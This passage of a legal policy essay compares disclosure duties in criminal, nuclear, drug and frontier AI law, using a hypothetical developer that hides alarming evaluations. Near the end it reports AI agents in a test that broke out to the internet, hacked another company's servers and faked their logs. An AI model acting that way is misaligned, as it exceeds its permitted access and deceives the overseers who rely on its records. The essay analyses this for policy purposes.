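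Park paid a fine of only $250, but the doctrine can lead to prison. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month sentences for a father and son whose company had sold eggs contaminated with salmonella. Prison is hard to justify for someone who did not know about a violation, and would be harder still to justify for an omission that required judgment about what was material. The doctrine does not extend to section 1001.

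Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting fraud at Enron, the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company must personally certify its annual and quarterly reports. They state that, to their knowledge, the report contains no material falsehood or misleading omission. An officer who knew nothing could honestly sign that statement, but the officers must also certify that they have set up controls to bring material information to their attention and have evaluated whether those controls work.

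A separate criminal provision requires the two officers to certify the company's periodic financial reports. An officer who knowingly signs a false certificate faces up to 10 years in prison, or up to 20 if the offence is wilful. Prosecutors must still prove to a jury that the officer knew the certificate was false. In 2005 a jury acquitted Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, the first chief executive charged under the act, although five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty.

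FirstEnergy's green sheets had the signatures but lacked the second part of this certification. A useful certificate for safety submissions would state which records the company searched and who confirmed that the search was complete.

### Does requiring knowledge reward ignorance?

A fault requirement protects people who make honest mistakes, which is a strong reason to have one in criminal law. The argument against relying on it for safety submissions has four premises:

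1. Under a knowledge standard, the company is liable only if the government can prove that somebody knew the submission was wrong.
2. The proof comes mainly from what employees read, wrote and told one another.
3. The company decides who receives test results and whether anyone records what they mean.
4. Keeping a bad result away from the authors can cost less than reporting it.

If all four are true, a knowledge standard gives some companies a reason not to look and not to write things down.

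The fourth premise is the most doubtful. A company that hides danger from its managers may have an accident as a result, and Davis-Besse stayed shut for two years after the discovery of the cavity. But in 2001 a long closure was only a possibility, whereas an early shutdown would have been expensive immediately. Wilful blindness also covers the crudest evasions, such as ordering staff not to report failures. It is much less effective against a company that has never set up a way for testers' doubts to reach the people who write to the regulator.

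Strict liability removes this advantage, because the company pays whether or not the authors knew. Its opponents reply that people who fear punishment for honest mistakes hedge every statement, call in lawyers and send the regulator everything they have. Good engineers may also refuse to sign submissions, or may leave the industry. The nuclear trade association raised a similar worry about employment even in response to the NRC's much narrower proposal on deliberate ignorance.

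This reply is persuasive about individuals but less so about companies. An engineer cannot search every file at a nuclear plant, but the company can pay people to do it. A materiality threshold and a modest fine for promptly corrected mistakes would also reduce the incentive to send the regulator everything. The best arrangement is probably close to that of nuclear law, with strict civil liability for the company and a requirement of knowledge for individuals, though knowledge should include wilful blindness. A later section considers whether such penalties lead companies to test less.

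### Nine evaluations out of twelve, with honest authors

Suppose the team that wrote the AI developer's report on its nine reassuring evaluations never saw the three alarming results, which the testers had stored in another folder. The team did not act knowingly or wilfully, so it has not violated section 1001. A manager who deliberately kept the results from the team might have violated it, because federal law also punishes a person who wilfully causes an innocent colleague to commit the criminal act.

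Under *Bank of New England*, a jury could combine the testers' knowledge of the scores with the authors' knowledge of what the report claimed. Prosecutors would still need to prove wilfulness. A court that followed the D.C. Circuit's reasoning would instead look for at least one person who knew both the scores and the claim.

If the authors had asked the testers to send only scores below the danger threshold because they suspected that others were above it, they would have been wilfully blind. If they noticed that three of the numbered evaluations were missing and did not ask why, they would more likely be reckless or negligent. The good-faith exception in the California and New York AI laws, discussed below, could lead to a similar dispute over whether not asking was reasonable.

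The developer would probably be liable under a negligence standard, since a careful company would keep a list of its evaluations and check the report against it. Under strict liability, the authors' ignorance would not matter, and the developer could argue only that the three results were not material.

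## The continuing duty to report: drug sponsors and the FDA

Drug companies must report safety information to the FDA from the first human trial until they stop selling the drug. They must also review the safety evidence they receive, whereas the nuclear rule on volunteering information applies only once a company has recognised that the information is significant. But drug law often lets the company judge whether its drug caused the harm, and a company that decides it did not may not have to report the harm.

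### During trials

eCFR's *IND safety reporting*, in the government's online edition of its regulations, sets the rules for drugs in human trials. They bind the trial's sponsor, usually the company developing the drug. It must report any suspected reaction that is both serious and unexpected. Serious reactions include death, a hospital stay, lasting disability and birth defects. A reaction is unexpected if the brochure that the sponsor gives to the trial's doctors does not list it, or lists only a milder or vaguer version. If the brochure mentions raised liver enzymes, for example, the death of liver tissue is still unexpected.

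The sponsor has 15 calendar days to tell the FDA and every doctor testing the drug, or seven days to tell the FDA if the reaction was fatal or life-threatening. The seven-day period starts when the sponsor first receives the information, but the 15-day period starts only when the sponsor determines that the information qualifies for reporting. A sponsor that deliberates for two months can therefore still meet the 15-day deadline, though it may have broken a separate duty to review safety information promptly.

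Sponsors must also report animal tests, laboratory work and other studies that suggest a significant risk to people, even if somebody else conducted them. Each report must list earlier reports of similar reactions and analyse the new reaction in light of them. This makes it harder to pass off a series of related injuries as isolated accidents.

### The application

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), a company that applies for approval must include reports of all the investigations it sponsored and any other information pertinent to the FDA's evaluation, whatever the source. "Pertinent" sets a materiality threshold for outside information, but the company must report its own studies regardless. The application must include even controlled trials that the company abandoned or has not finished, with the protocol and a short account of the results. An AI developer under such a rule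 would have to submit all twelve of its cyberattack evaluations, and could not withhold the three alarming ones by arguing that they were immaterial.

Because evidence keeps arriving while the FDA reviews the application, the company must send a safety update four months after filing, another if it resubmits after a refusal, and more whenever the FDA asks. The updates cover new information that may reasonably affect the warnings on the draft label. They also include the individual records of patients who died during a study or left it because of an adverse event. The records of the 30 patients who left a trial early would show the liver damage that the half-truth concealed.

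### After approval

Once a drug is on sale, many more people take it and rarer reactions appear. eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* gives the company 15 days to report any serious event not listed on the drug's label. Other events go into periodic reports, quarterly for the first three years and annually after that. eCFR's *Other postmarketing reports* requires a separate annual report that summarizes significant new safety information and includes the results of completed unpublished trials and the status of continuing studies.

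| Source of the information | What the company reports | Deadline | Must the company suspect the drug? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial before approval | Unexpected fatal or life-threatening reactions | 7 days after receiving the information | Yes |
| Trial before approval | Other serious, unexpected reactions | 15 days after determining that they qualify | Yes |
| Doctors and patients after approval | Serious, unexpected events | 15 days after receiving the information | No |
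| Company study after approval | Serious, unexpected events | 15 days after receiving the information | Yes |
| American doctors and patients after approval | All other events | Next periodic report | No |

### Who decides whether the drug was to blame

People in drug trials are often already ill. If an elderly patient with diabetes has a heart attack, nobody can tell from that case alone whether the drug caused it. According to a summary of the FDA's December 2025 guidance by WCG, a clinical trials company, the doctor running the trial must immediately report every serious event to the sponsor, whatever the cause, and assess whether the drug might be responsible. An event counts as serious if either the doctor or the sponsor thinks it is, but the sponsor decides whether the evidence that the drug caused it warrants a report to the FDA.

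The sponsor must report an event as a suspected reaction only if there is evidence to suggest that the drug caused it. One case is enough for an injury that is rare and strongly associated with drugs, such as certain kinds of liver damage. If the event often occurs in the patient group even without the drug, as heart attacks do in diabetics, the evidence normally has to come from comparing groups. The sponsor reports the heart attacks if an analysis shows that they are more frequent among patients taking the drug than among those not taking it.

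That comparison gives the sponsor a lot of discretion because the sponsor chooses how to group the events. Counting heart attacks, chest pain and heart failure separately may make each difference look like chance. The rules require the sponsor to review and investigate safety information promptly, so refusing to look would be a violation, but a prompt, weak analysis is much harder to challenge.

The FDA has a good reason not to require a report of every event as it happens. It issued its 2010 rule, *Investigational New Drug Safety Reporting Requirements for Human Drug and Biological Products*, to get more relevant and useful information. In a 2016 journal article, FDA staff judged only 22 of a sample of 160 urgent reports from cancer trials to be informative. Companies seem to send too many single cases, but they may still send too little analysis. A company could report many individual heart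 attacks without ever mentioning that its drug appeared to double the rate.

After approval, the company must pass on any serious, unexpected event reported by a doctor or patient, even if it is sure that the drug was not responsible. For events in its own studies, it must send a 15-day alert only if it concludes that there is a reasonable possibility that the drug was the cause. The periodic reports leave out study events, except those already sent as alerts.

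An event that the company blames on something other than the drug may therefore reach the FDA only in a trial summary in the annual report. A trial counts as complete one year after it ends. If it ended just after the anniversary of the drug's approval, the summary could arrive more than two years later. Significant new safety information must go into the annual report sooner, but the company is the first to judge what is significant.

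Two other provisions reduce a company's temptation to leave out adverse events. Reporting an event is not an admission that the drug caused it, so the report is less dangerous to the company in a later lawsuit. For drugs on sale, the company must also keep records for ten years of every adverse event it knows about, and FDA inspectors can compare those records with what it reported.

An AI developer would have to make a similar judgment if it thought its three alarming scores came from a faulty test. If the law treated evaluations like a drug company's own studies after approval, the developer could hold the scores back once it concluded that the test was faulty. If the law treated them like reports from doctors, the developer would have to submit the scores and explain the fault. The second approach is better where results are few and the possible harm is large, because the regulator can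 then check the explanation.

### What a company risks

Failing to make a required report is a federal crime, and PolicyRisk lists it among the acts that federal food and drug law prohibits. As in Park's case, prosecutors do not have to prove, for a first offence, that anybody knew of the violation. The maximum prison sentence is one year, or three if the offender intended to defraud or mislead. The fines in the food and drug law itself are trivial for a drug company, but under the general sentencing statute a court can fine the company twice what it gained.

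The FDA can also withdraw its approval if an application "contains any untrue statement of a material fact", under Congress' *P.L. 75–717* (1938), the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The NRC extended a similar phrase, "material false statement", to silence in 1976, and the FDA has done the same with its own phrase. FDA's *Application Integrity Policy*, a set of staff procedures, defines an untrue statement to include the omission of a fact. The procedures do not bind the courts, and after *Thompson* and *Macquarie* a company would have a strong argument that a pure omission is not a statement. The FDA does not need the definition for reports due after approval, because failing to make them is a separate ground for withdrawal.

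Withdrawing a drug that works is an awkward sanction because patients lose it too. Civil fines would be more flexible, but they cover only some submissions. The U.S. Code's *Civil penalties* section on drug applications, for instance, penalises knowing misstatements about generic drugs but does not cover applications for new drugs.

The FDA developed another response after a scandal over generic drugs. Investigations that began in 1988 found that four FDA employees had accepted illegal gratuities from manufacturers and that eleven companies had falsified data, according to the FDA's *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities* (1991). When investigators found fraud or discrepancies in one of a company's applications, they usually found more in others. The FDA therefore decided it could not discard the bad data and trust the rest.

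Under the 1991 policy, the FDA stops its scientific review of every pending application whose data it seriously doubts. The agency inspects the company and expects it to hire outside consultants for an audit, remove the people involved from positions of authority over FDA matters, and commit in writing to a plan to prevent a repeat. Review resumes once the FDA is satisfied that the data are reliable. If an application contains fraudulent data, the company ordinarily must file a new application rather than just replace the data, and its most senior executive should certify that the new application is accurate.

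This can harm a company more than a fine, because one dishonest application may delay its other products. The FDA does not have to find an intention to deceive. *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities; Final Policy* (1991), the FDA notice adopting the policy, explains that sloppiness can also make data unreliable. But the agency generally looks for a pattern or practice of misconduct, usually affecting at least two applications, and it can keep reviewing an important new medicine despite its doubts.

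One commenter on the policy noted that a company that discovered its own fraud would have no incentive to come forward if the FDA was unlikely to find out. The FDA agreed the issue was important but left it for its wider policy on sanctions. The Justice Department now offers companies a way to avoid prosecution if they report their own misconduct, cooperate and correct the problem. FDA Law Blog's *What Does DOJ’s New Corporate Enforcement Policy Mean* (2026) identified only one company that had benefited from the department-wide version of this policy by April 2026, in a bribery case.

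### GlaxoSmithKline and Avandia

Between 2001 and 2007, GlaxoSmithKline omitted data on several studies of its diabetes drug Avandia from required reports to the FDA. Two of the studies came after European regulators asked about the drug's effects on the heart, according to the Justice Department's *GlaxoSmithKline to Plead Guilty and Pay $3 Billion to Resolve Fraud Allegations*.

In May 2007, two outside researchers combined 42 trials and found that the odds of a heart attack were 43% higher among patients on Avandia. They could do this partly because GSK had put trial results on a public website, as it had agreed to do when it settled a lawsuit over its antidepressant Paxil. The FDA then required prominent warnings about heart failure and heart attacks. It later restricted the drug, but lifted most of the restrictions in 2013 after a re-evaluation of a large trial did not confirm the higher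 risk. The reporting duty did not depend on whether Avandia was dangerous, just as VEPCO's liability at North Anna did not depend on whether the fault was active.

On 5 July 2012 GSK pleaded guilty to failing to report the data, and a federal judge in Boston fined it $242,612,800 for that offence. The law firm Hunton quotes the plea agreement, in which GSK "expressly and unequivocally admits" the crimes. GSK paid another $657 million to settle civil claims that it had misrepresented Avandia's safety to doctors and others. Both sums were part of a $3 billion settlement, which also covered false price reports and the illegal promotion of the antidepressants Paxil and Wellbutrin.

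The Justice Department's *GlaxoSmithKline Pleads Guilty and is Sentenced to Pay One Billion Dollars* (2012) acknowledges that GSK had given the FDA the missing Avandia data in other forms. GSK's crime was leaving them out of the annual reports, which the FDA uses to decide whether a drug is still safe and to spot trends. Requiring specified data in a specified report at least makes it more likely that the right official will see them, although a company might reasonably object that the agency already has the information. Boeing had also told some FAA staff about its flight-control software, but the people who needed to know about it did not.

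The fine was far larger than the $28 million Davis-Besse agreement, though Avandia's worldwide sales were around $3 billion in 2006 alone. Stuart Delery of the Justice Department acknowledged a long-standing complaint that drug companies treated such settlements as a "cost of doing business" (Delery, in *Acting Assistant Attorney General for the Civil Division Stuart F. Delery Speaks*). The plea agreement therefore also required GSK, for five years, to report probable violations of its promotional and reporting duties and to have its American president and its board certify compliance annually. Each day's delay would cost $20,000. GSK also agreed to publish all its studies in humans, including those with unfavourable results.

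Individuals are harder to punish than companies. Prosecutors charged a GSK lawyer, Lauren Stevens, with obstruction and false statements for withholding promotional slides from the FDA during an inquiry into Wellbutrin, but a judge acquitted her in 2011 because she had relied in good faith on outside lawyers' advice.

### AveXis and Zolgensma

Zolgensma is a gene therapy for spinal muscular atrophy, a disease that kills many infants before the age of two. AveXis, which Novartis had bought in 2018, developed it and priced it at $2.1 million per patient. The FDA approved it on 24 May 2019. On 28 June, AveXis told the agency that somebody had manipulated data in the application.

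The company had known of the problem since at least 14 March, according to an FDA memorandum described in *FDA Reviewing Data Manipulation in Application for Novartis Gene Therapy Zolgensma* (Mezher, 2019). The data came from a test of the therapy's potency in mice. AveXis had used one version of the product in its first trial and another in a later one, and the test helped to show that the two versions were comparable. If they were not, the first trial's results would be weaker evidence about the product on sale. The FDA found no sign that anyone had altered data from human patients.

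Wilson Bryan, the senior FDA official who wrote the memorandum, believed that the agency would have approved Zolgensma anyway, but not by its target date of 31 May. The false data were therefore very probably material, even though the outcome would have been the same. The silence may also have been valuable, since Zolgensma earned $361 million in its first seven months or so, about $50 million a month.

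Novartis (2019) called its disclosure voluntary and said that AveXis had begun investigating immediately and had told the FDA once it had interim conclusions. The chief executive, Vasant Narasimhan, denied that the company had waited for approval. Companies need time to check an allegation, but AveXis could have told the FDA in March that it was investigating one and let the agency decide whether to wait.

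The FDA's first response was severe. In its *Statement on data accuracy issues with recently approved gene therapy*, the agency said that the law requires truthful, complete and accurate data and that civil or criminal penalties were possible. Inspectors who had just visited an AveXis site in San Diego recorded five failings, including incomplete laboratory records. Novartis dismissed two senior AveXis executives, the brothers Brian and Allan Kaspar. Through his lawyer, Brian Kaspar denied any wrongdoing.

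In March 2020 the FDA closed the case without penalty, and Zolgensma stayed on the market. The agency classified the inspection as "Voluntary Action Indicated", meaning that inspectors found objectionable conditions that did not justify regulatory action. Brennan (2020), in *FDA Closes Zolgensma Data Manipulation Case Without Any Regulatory Action*, warned that other companies might conclude that they could keep quiet until after approval. The main lasting change was a promise Novartis had volunteered in *AveXis data integrity* (2019) to tell the FDA within five business days of any credible allegation about data in a pending application.

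There were reasons for leniency. The therapy worked, and withdrawing it would have harmed dying children. The 1991 policy generally leaves a problem in a single application to the ordinary review process. Even the safety-update rule for conventional drugs might not have required AveXis to disclose the problem. That rule covers new information that could affect the label's warnings, and the discovery that an old mouse test was false might not qualify. Heavy punishment might also have discouraged other companies from disclosing similar problems.

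The last reason would be more persuasive if AveXis had come forward before approval. A regulator that wants companies to confess should reward them for doing so while the information can still affect its decision. The FDA treated this late disclosure so mildly that companies have little more to gain by disclosing early. Novartis's five-day promise would make a sensible legal rule because its deadline does not depend on how long the company spends investigating.

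### Why patients cannot sue over fraud on the agency

The Supreme Court ruled in *Buckman Co. v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001) that injured patients cannot sue a company under state law for deceiving the FDA, even if the agency takes no action. About 5,000 people said that bone screws in their spines had injured them, according to LSU Law's *Supreme Court Rejects State Law Fraud on the FDA Claim*. The FDA had refused to clear the device for spinal surgery. The manufacturer, AcroMed, and its consultant, Buckman, then split the device into parts and obtained clearance for use in the long bones of the arms and legs. The patients alleged that the companies had lied to the FDA about the intended use, and that the screws would not otherwise have reached the market.

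All nine justices ruled against the plaintiffs. The majority held that federal law overrides state-law claims of this kind, because the relationship between a federal agency and the companies it regulates is a federal matter. Congress had reserved enforcement of the act to the federal government. The FDA also has to balance punishing fraud against other aims, such as getting useful devices to patients quickly, and lawsuits under the laws of 50 states could upset that balance.

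The Court also worried that companies would submit too much. A company might give the FDA everything it wanted and still fear that a jury would later find the disclosure inadequate. To protect itself, it would send the agency a "deluge of information" that nobody there needed, which would slow reviews. The Court had the same concern about shareholders in *TSC*. The uninformative reports from cancer trials suggest that the danger is real, although companies sent them without any threat of such lawsuits.

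Critics object that *Buckman* leaves enforcement to the agency that the company deceived. The FDA cannot act on a fraud it has not noticed, and patients' lawyers can obtain internal documents that the agency never saw. Even when the FDA knows, as it did with Zolgensma, it may have reasons not to act. It may depend on the company for a medicine, or be embarrassed at having approved it.

The objection is strong but slightly overstated. Patients can still sue over inadequate warnings, as the plaintiff in *Wyeth v Levine* did successfully, and may be able to use evidence of what the company hid. Whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf over false claims for public money, though in 2016 a federal appeals court rejected one such case about a medical device, partly because the FDA had left the device on the market. *Buckman* matters most where a patient has no other claim. For example,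 a former Michigan law protected makers of approved drugs from injury suits unless they had defrauded the FDA. Appeals courts disagreed about whether *Buckman* blocked that exception, and the Supreme Court split four to four on it in 2008.

Justice Stevens, joined by Justice Thomas, agreed with the result in *Buckman* but suggested that a lawsuit could proceed if the FDA itself had found fraud and had taken the steps needed to remove the product from the market. A jury would then not have to guess what the agency would have done, and the lawsuit would support federal enforcement instead of interfering with it. This approach would meet most of the majority's concerns and give injured people some remedy, but it would not help them when the FDA never discovers the fraud, or discovers it and leaves the product on sale.

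### Fines in the European Union

The European Union relies more on fines that grow with a company's size. Under a 2007 regulation, the European Commission can fine a company up to 5% of its annual EU turnover for intentional or negligent breaches of certain duties, including drug-safety reporting and the accuracy and completeness of applications. A company with €10 billion in EU sales could therefore be fined up to €500 million, and the Commission would not have to calculate how much the company gained from the breach. If the breach continues, the Commission can add daily penalties of up to 2.5% of average daily turnover. The regulation covers medicines approved for the whole Union, while member states set their own penalties for medicines they approve nationally.

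## What the frontier AI laws require and punish

California and New York penalise AI developers for misleading statements about catastrophic risk, including half-truths. Neither state generally requires developers to provide complete information, as the nuclear rule does. A developer that omits a bad result without saying so can still break these laws, but only indirectly, because it must publish summaries of certain risk assessments and their results, and the state can fine it for a document that lacks them. The European Union can impose much larger fines for incomplete information, mainly when the developer is responding to a regulator's request.

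### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025), usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A company that has trained or begun to train such a model is a frontier developer. If it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and has further duties.

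A large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk, including the thresholds above which it considers a model's capabilities dangerous. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises the risk assessments it made under the framework, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models, normally every three months. Smaller frontier developers only have to publish basic facts about a model, such as its release date and intended uses. Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury.

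The definition of catastrophic risk covers only a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user. A model that guides a human hacker through an attack therefore falls outside the definition, even if its advice is expert.

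*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the thinking behind the act. The state trusts developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. However, the act provides little for this checking. The Office of Emergency Services receives summaries but gets no express power to demand the tests behind them.

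### The ban on misleading statements

SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to make "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its frontier models or about how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer must also not mislead anyone about whether it follows its framework. *Thompson* left open whether section 1001 covers half-truths, but SB 53 clearly does, because it bans misleading statements as well as false ones. The ban extends beyond official documents and would apply to a blog post, an interview or testimony to legislators.

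The ban on misleading statements applies only when a developer makes a statement, however. A developer that says nothing about a danger does not violate it, just as Macquarie's silence about fuel oil fell outside Rule 10b-5(b).

SB 53's good-faith exception covers a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". A statement must meet both conditions, so an honest but careless one is still a violation, which makes the standard close to negligence. SB 53 does not specify who must prove good faith, though courts usually leave that to the party relying on an exception.

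The NRC's commissioners made a similar allowance in the North Anna case, but only for a consultant's honest and careful opinion, while California's exception also covers plain facts. A decent argument for the California exception is that developers publish far more about their models than the law requires, in system cards that can run to hundreds of pages, and strict liability for every sentence would give them a reason to publish less. Much of what they write is also judgment about poorly understood systems. The argument is weak for facts that a company can check in its own files, such as how many evaluations it ran. A court could refuse to excuse errors about such facts by holding that they were not "reasonable", since it is seldom reasonable for a large company to report test results without checking that it has all of them.

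The law is harder to apply when the people who wrote a report were honest but someone else in the company kept a result from them. Under the act, the statement is the developer's, so a court should probably ask whether the company as a whole acted reasonably. A company that kept the writers uninformed would struggle to show that it did.

### How the California bill shrank

SB 53 lost several provisions on omissions during the summer of 2025. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the changes and attributes them to the concerns of the bill's opponents. The analysis was for a hearing on 11 September, when the amended text was six days old. The Governor signed the bill on 29 September. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened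 it.

| Subject | Earlier in 2025 | As enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Results in the transparency report | The results of any risk assessment under the developer's protocol | Summaries of assessments and their results |
| Assessments of in-house use | Published | Summaries sent confidentially to the state |
| Misleading statements | Banned without exception | Banned, with the good-faith exception |
| Cyberattacks | Conducting or assisting an attack | Attacks without meaningful human oversight |
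| Independent audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |

The enacted text omits two requirements that the bill's author had agreed to, according to the same committee's July analysis. Transparency reports would have had to document any tests against a developer's danger thresholds, together with the results, and developers would have had to tell the attorney general when a model first crossed some of those thresholds. These rules would have made selective reporting much harder. For example, a developer with three cyberattack scores above its own threshold could hardly have left them out of its report.

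### New York's two versions

New York passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025. Its original text did mention omissions. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) records that a large developer was not to "knowingly make false or materially misleading statements or omissions" in or about the documents the act required. The maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

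This fell short of a duty of completeness. The words "false or materially misleading" most naturally apply to omissions as well as statements, so an omission would have been a violation only if it misled. But prosecutors in a civil case could have pointed to the document as a whole. They would not have needed to find a particular sentence that the missing fact made misleading, which *Macquarie* requires under securities law.

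The original act also required developers to record the tests and results used in their assessments, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the procedure, and to keep the records while the model was in use and for five years afterward. Anyone who obtained those records could have compared them with what the developer published. A developer might have argued that a discarded test was never "used" in an assessment, but it would have had to defend discarding it.

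In 2026 New York replaced this text with one modelled on California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the change as aligning the two laws more closely. The new version, set out in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It drops the word "omissions" and the record-keeping rule, and copies California's ban and its good-faith exception. The maximum penalty falls to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

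The amendment did make the law stricter in one respect. The original covered only knowing deception, but the new text also covers careless misstatements. This increases the legal risk for a company whose report writers never saw the bad results. A company that deliberately omits results and words its report carefully faces less risk than it did under the original.

New York also differs from California in requiring a developer to describe its framework "in detail". A developer in New York must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to support a reasonable belief that one has happened, while California allows 15 days from discovery. The NRC's rule on volunteering information was weak because a company could put off reaching a conclusion, and New York's wording leaves less room for that.

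Large frontier developers must also file a disclosure statement with a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services and renew it whenever the information materially changes. A company that fails to correct false information in the statement faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. This is a continuing duty, but the listed contents are only names, addresses, owners and contacts. The office may require more information, and it may also consider new reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. It could use these powers to ask for a complete list of evaluations, which would achieve much of what a completeness duty would without new legislation.

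Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Illinois law has the same ban, exception and penalties as New York's, but from 2028 it also requires an annual independent audit of each large frontier developer, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). An auditor with access to a developer's test records could notice that a published summary omits some results. California adopted standards for independent AI audits in September 2026, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

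### The indirect duty to include bad results

California and New York can fine a large frontier developer that "fails to publish or transmit a compliant document". One such document is the transparency report, which must summarize the developer's assessments under its framework and "the results of those assessments". A report that omits the results of some assessments arguably does not comply, even if every sentence in it is true and not misleading.

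Developers would reply that the law requires summaries, and every summary leaves things out. They could add that California's legislators considered a draft that required the results themselves, then chose weaker words. The second argument is stronger, because courts sometimes read meaning into a deleted phrase. But SB 53 requires courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, and one stated purpose is to give the government and the public "timely and accurate information".

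The sensible reading is that a summary may omit detail but not the existence of unfavourable results. A developer could comply with one sentence stating that nine cyberattack evaluations fell below its threshold and three exceeded it. If it left out the three, it would be summarising only the favourable assessments.

This route is in one way harsher than the ban on misleading statements, because the good-faith exception applies only to the ban. Neither state's penalty section requires fault for a document that fails to comply, so a developer could be liable even if the people who wrote the document didn't know about the missing results. California's late amendment softened the ban but not the rule on what developers must publish, a difference that may have been unintended.

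A developer can also be fined for breaking its own framework. If the framework promises to publish every evaluation against a threshold, leaving one out is a violation even if the statute doesn't require publishing it. According to Fortune (2026), a watchdog group accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking its own framework, the first public allegation of this kind against a developer.

### Where the duty runs out

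The transparency report covers only assessments that the developer made under its framework, which it writes itself. A company could write a framework that commits it to few tests, and tests that a research team ran out of curiosity might fall outside the report. The rule on in-house use is wider. It requires summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from that use, but those summaries go only to the state.

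Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A developer might well claim that alarming scores on cyberattack tests qualify, but it must normally describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. A redaction therefore does less harm than a silent omission, because readers learn that something is missing and investigators know what to ask for.

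A transparency report is due when a developer releases a new or substantially modified model. If the developer runs more evaluations a month later and the results are bad, no clause requires it to update the report. It also does not have to correct an incident report. A developer that learns more about an incident after reporting it "may file an amended report", so it could report ten affected people, discover that there were thousands, and leave the first figure on file. However, repeating the old figure in a new statement could be misleading. The FDA's reporting rules do not give drug companies the same freedom to leave reports uncorrected or out of date.

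The definition of a critical safety incident also excludes a lot. It covers theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) if somebody is killed or injured, harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control that causes death or injury. The fourth category is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but this counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

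In the summer of 2026, AI agents in an internal cybersecurity test at OpenAI gained unauthorised access to the internet and broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. According to Mission Local, they also faked parts of their activity logs. A state official told a legislative hearing in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Nobody had died or been hurt, so most of the definition did not apply. The incident arguably fit the fourth category, since the test was meant to measure hacking and not deception, but that category also required a finding that catastrophic risk had materially increased. The July 2025 draft did not have this condition and also counted loss of control that damaged property, so it would probably have required a report. OpenAI disclosed the incident itself and later asked California to strengthen the law, according to The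 Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

Finally, the penalty sections in both states apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk, but neither section provides a fine if it does. The leading companies all have revenue far above the $500 million threshold, but a well-funded start-up with a powerful model and few customers would fall below it.

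### Employees who know what is missing

An omission can't be seen in the document itself, so the state will often depend on someone inside the company to reveal it. SB 53 bars frontier developers from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" who reports a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the report and may make it to the attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people within the company. Large frontier developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give each person who uses it monthly updates, and share the reports with officers and directors each quarter.

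An employee who sues over retaliation must show that the report was probably a contributing factor. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have acted the same way without the report.

A covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The people who run dangerous-capability evaluations would usually qualify, but an engineer on another team who came across the results might not. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility in this way. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report a breach of the law, including a violation of the act, so the narrowing matters more for dangers that break no law, which include many omissions.

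Contractors lost all the protection the July draft had given them. That draft had also barred developers from using contracts to stop outside firms that assess catastrophic risk from going to the attorney general. Those firms are among the few outsiders who know which tests a developer ran, and a confidentiality agreement can now keep them quiet. New York's act has no whistleblower rules of its own.

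### Models below the threshold

All of these duties depend on the 10^26 threshold, which may already be too high. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

Those models are not frontier models if Anthropic counted operations as the statutes do, including the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification. For a model below the threshold, Anthropic has no duty under SB 53 to publish a transparency report or report an incident. The ban on misleading statements does not apply either, because the act defines catastrophic risk by reference to frontier models. Anthropic publishes system cards for its models anyway, but SB 53 would not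 penalise a half-truth in the card for a model below the threshold.

The company would remain a frontier developer as long as it had trained, or begun to train, at least one model above the computing-power threshold. The whistleblower rules are also broader than the rest of the act, because they define catastrophic risk by reference to all foundation models, regardless of the computing power used to train them. An Anthropic employee could therefore have legal protection for reporting a danger that Anthropic had no duty to disclose.

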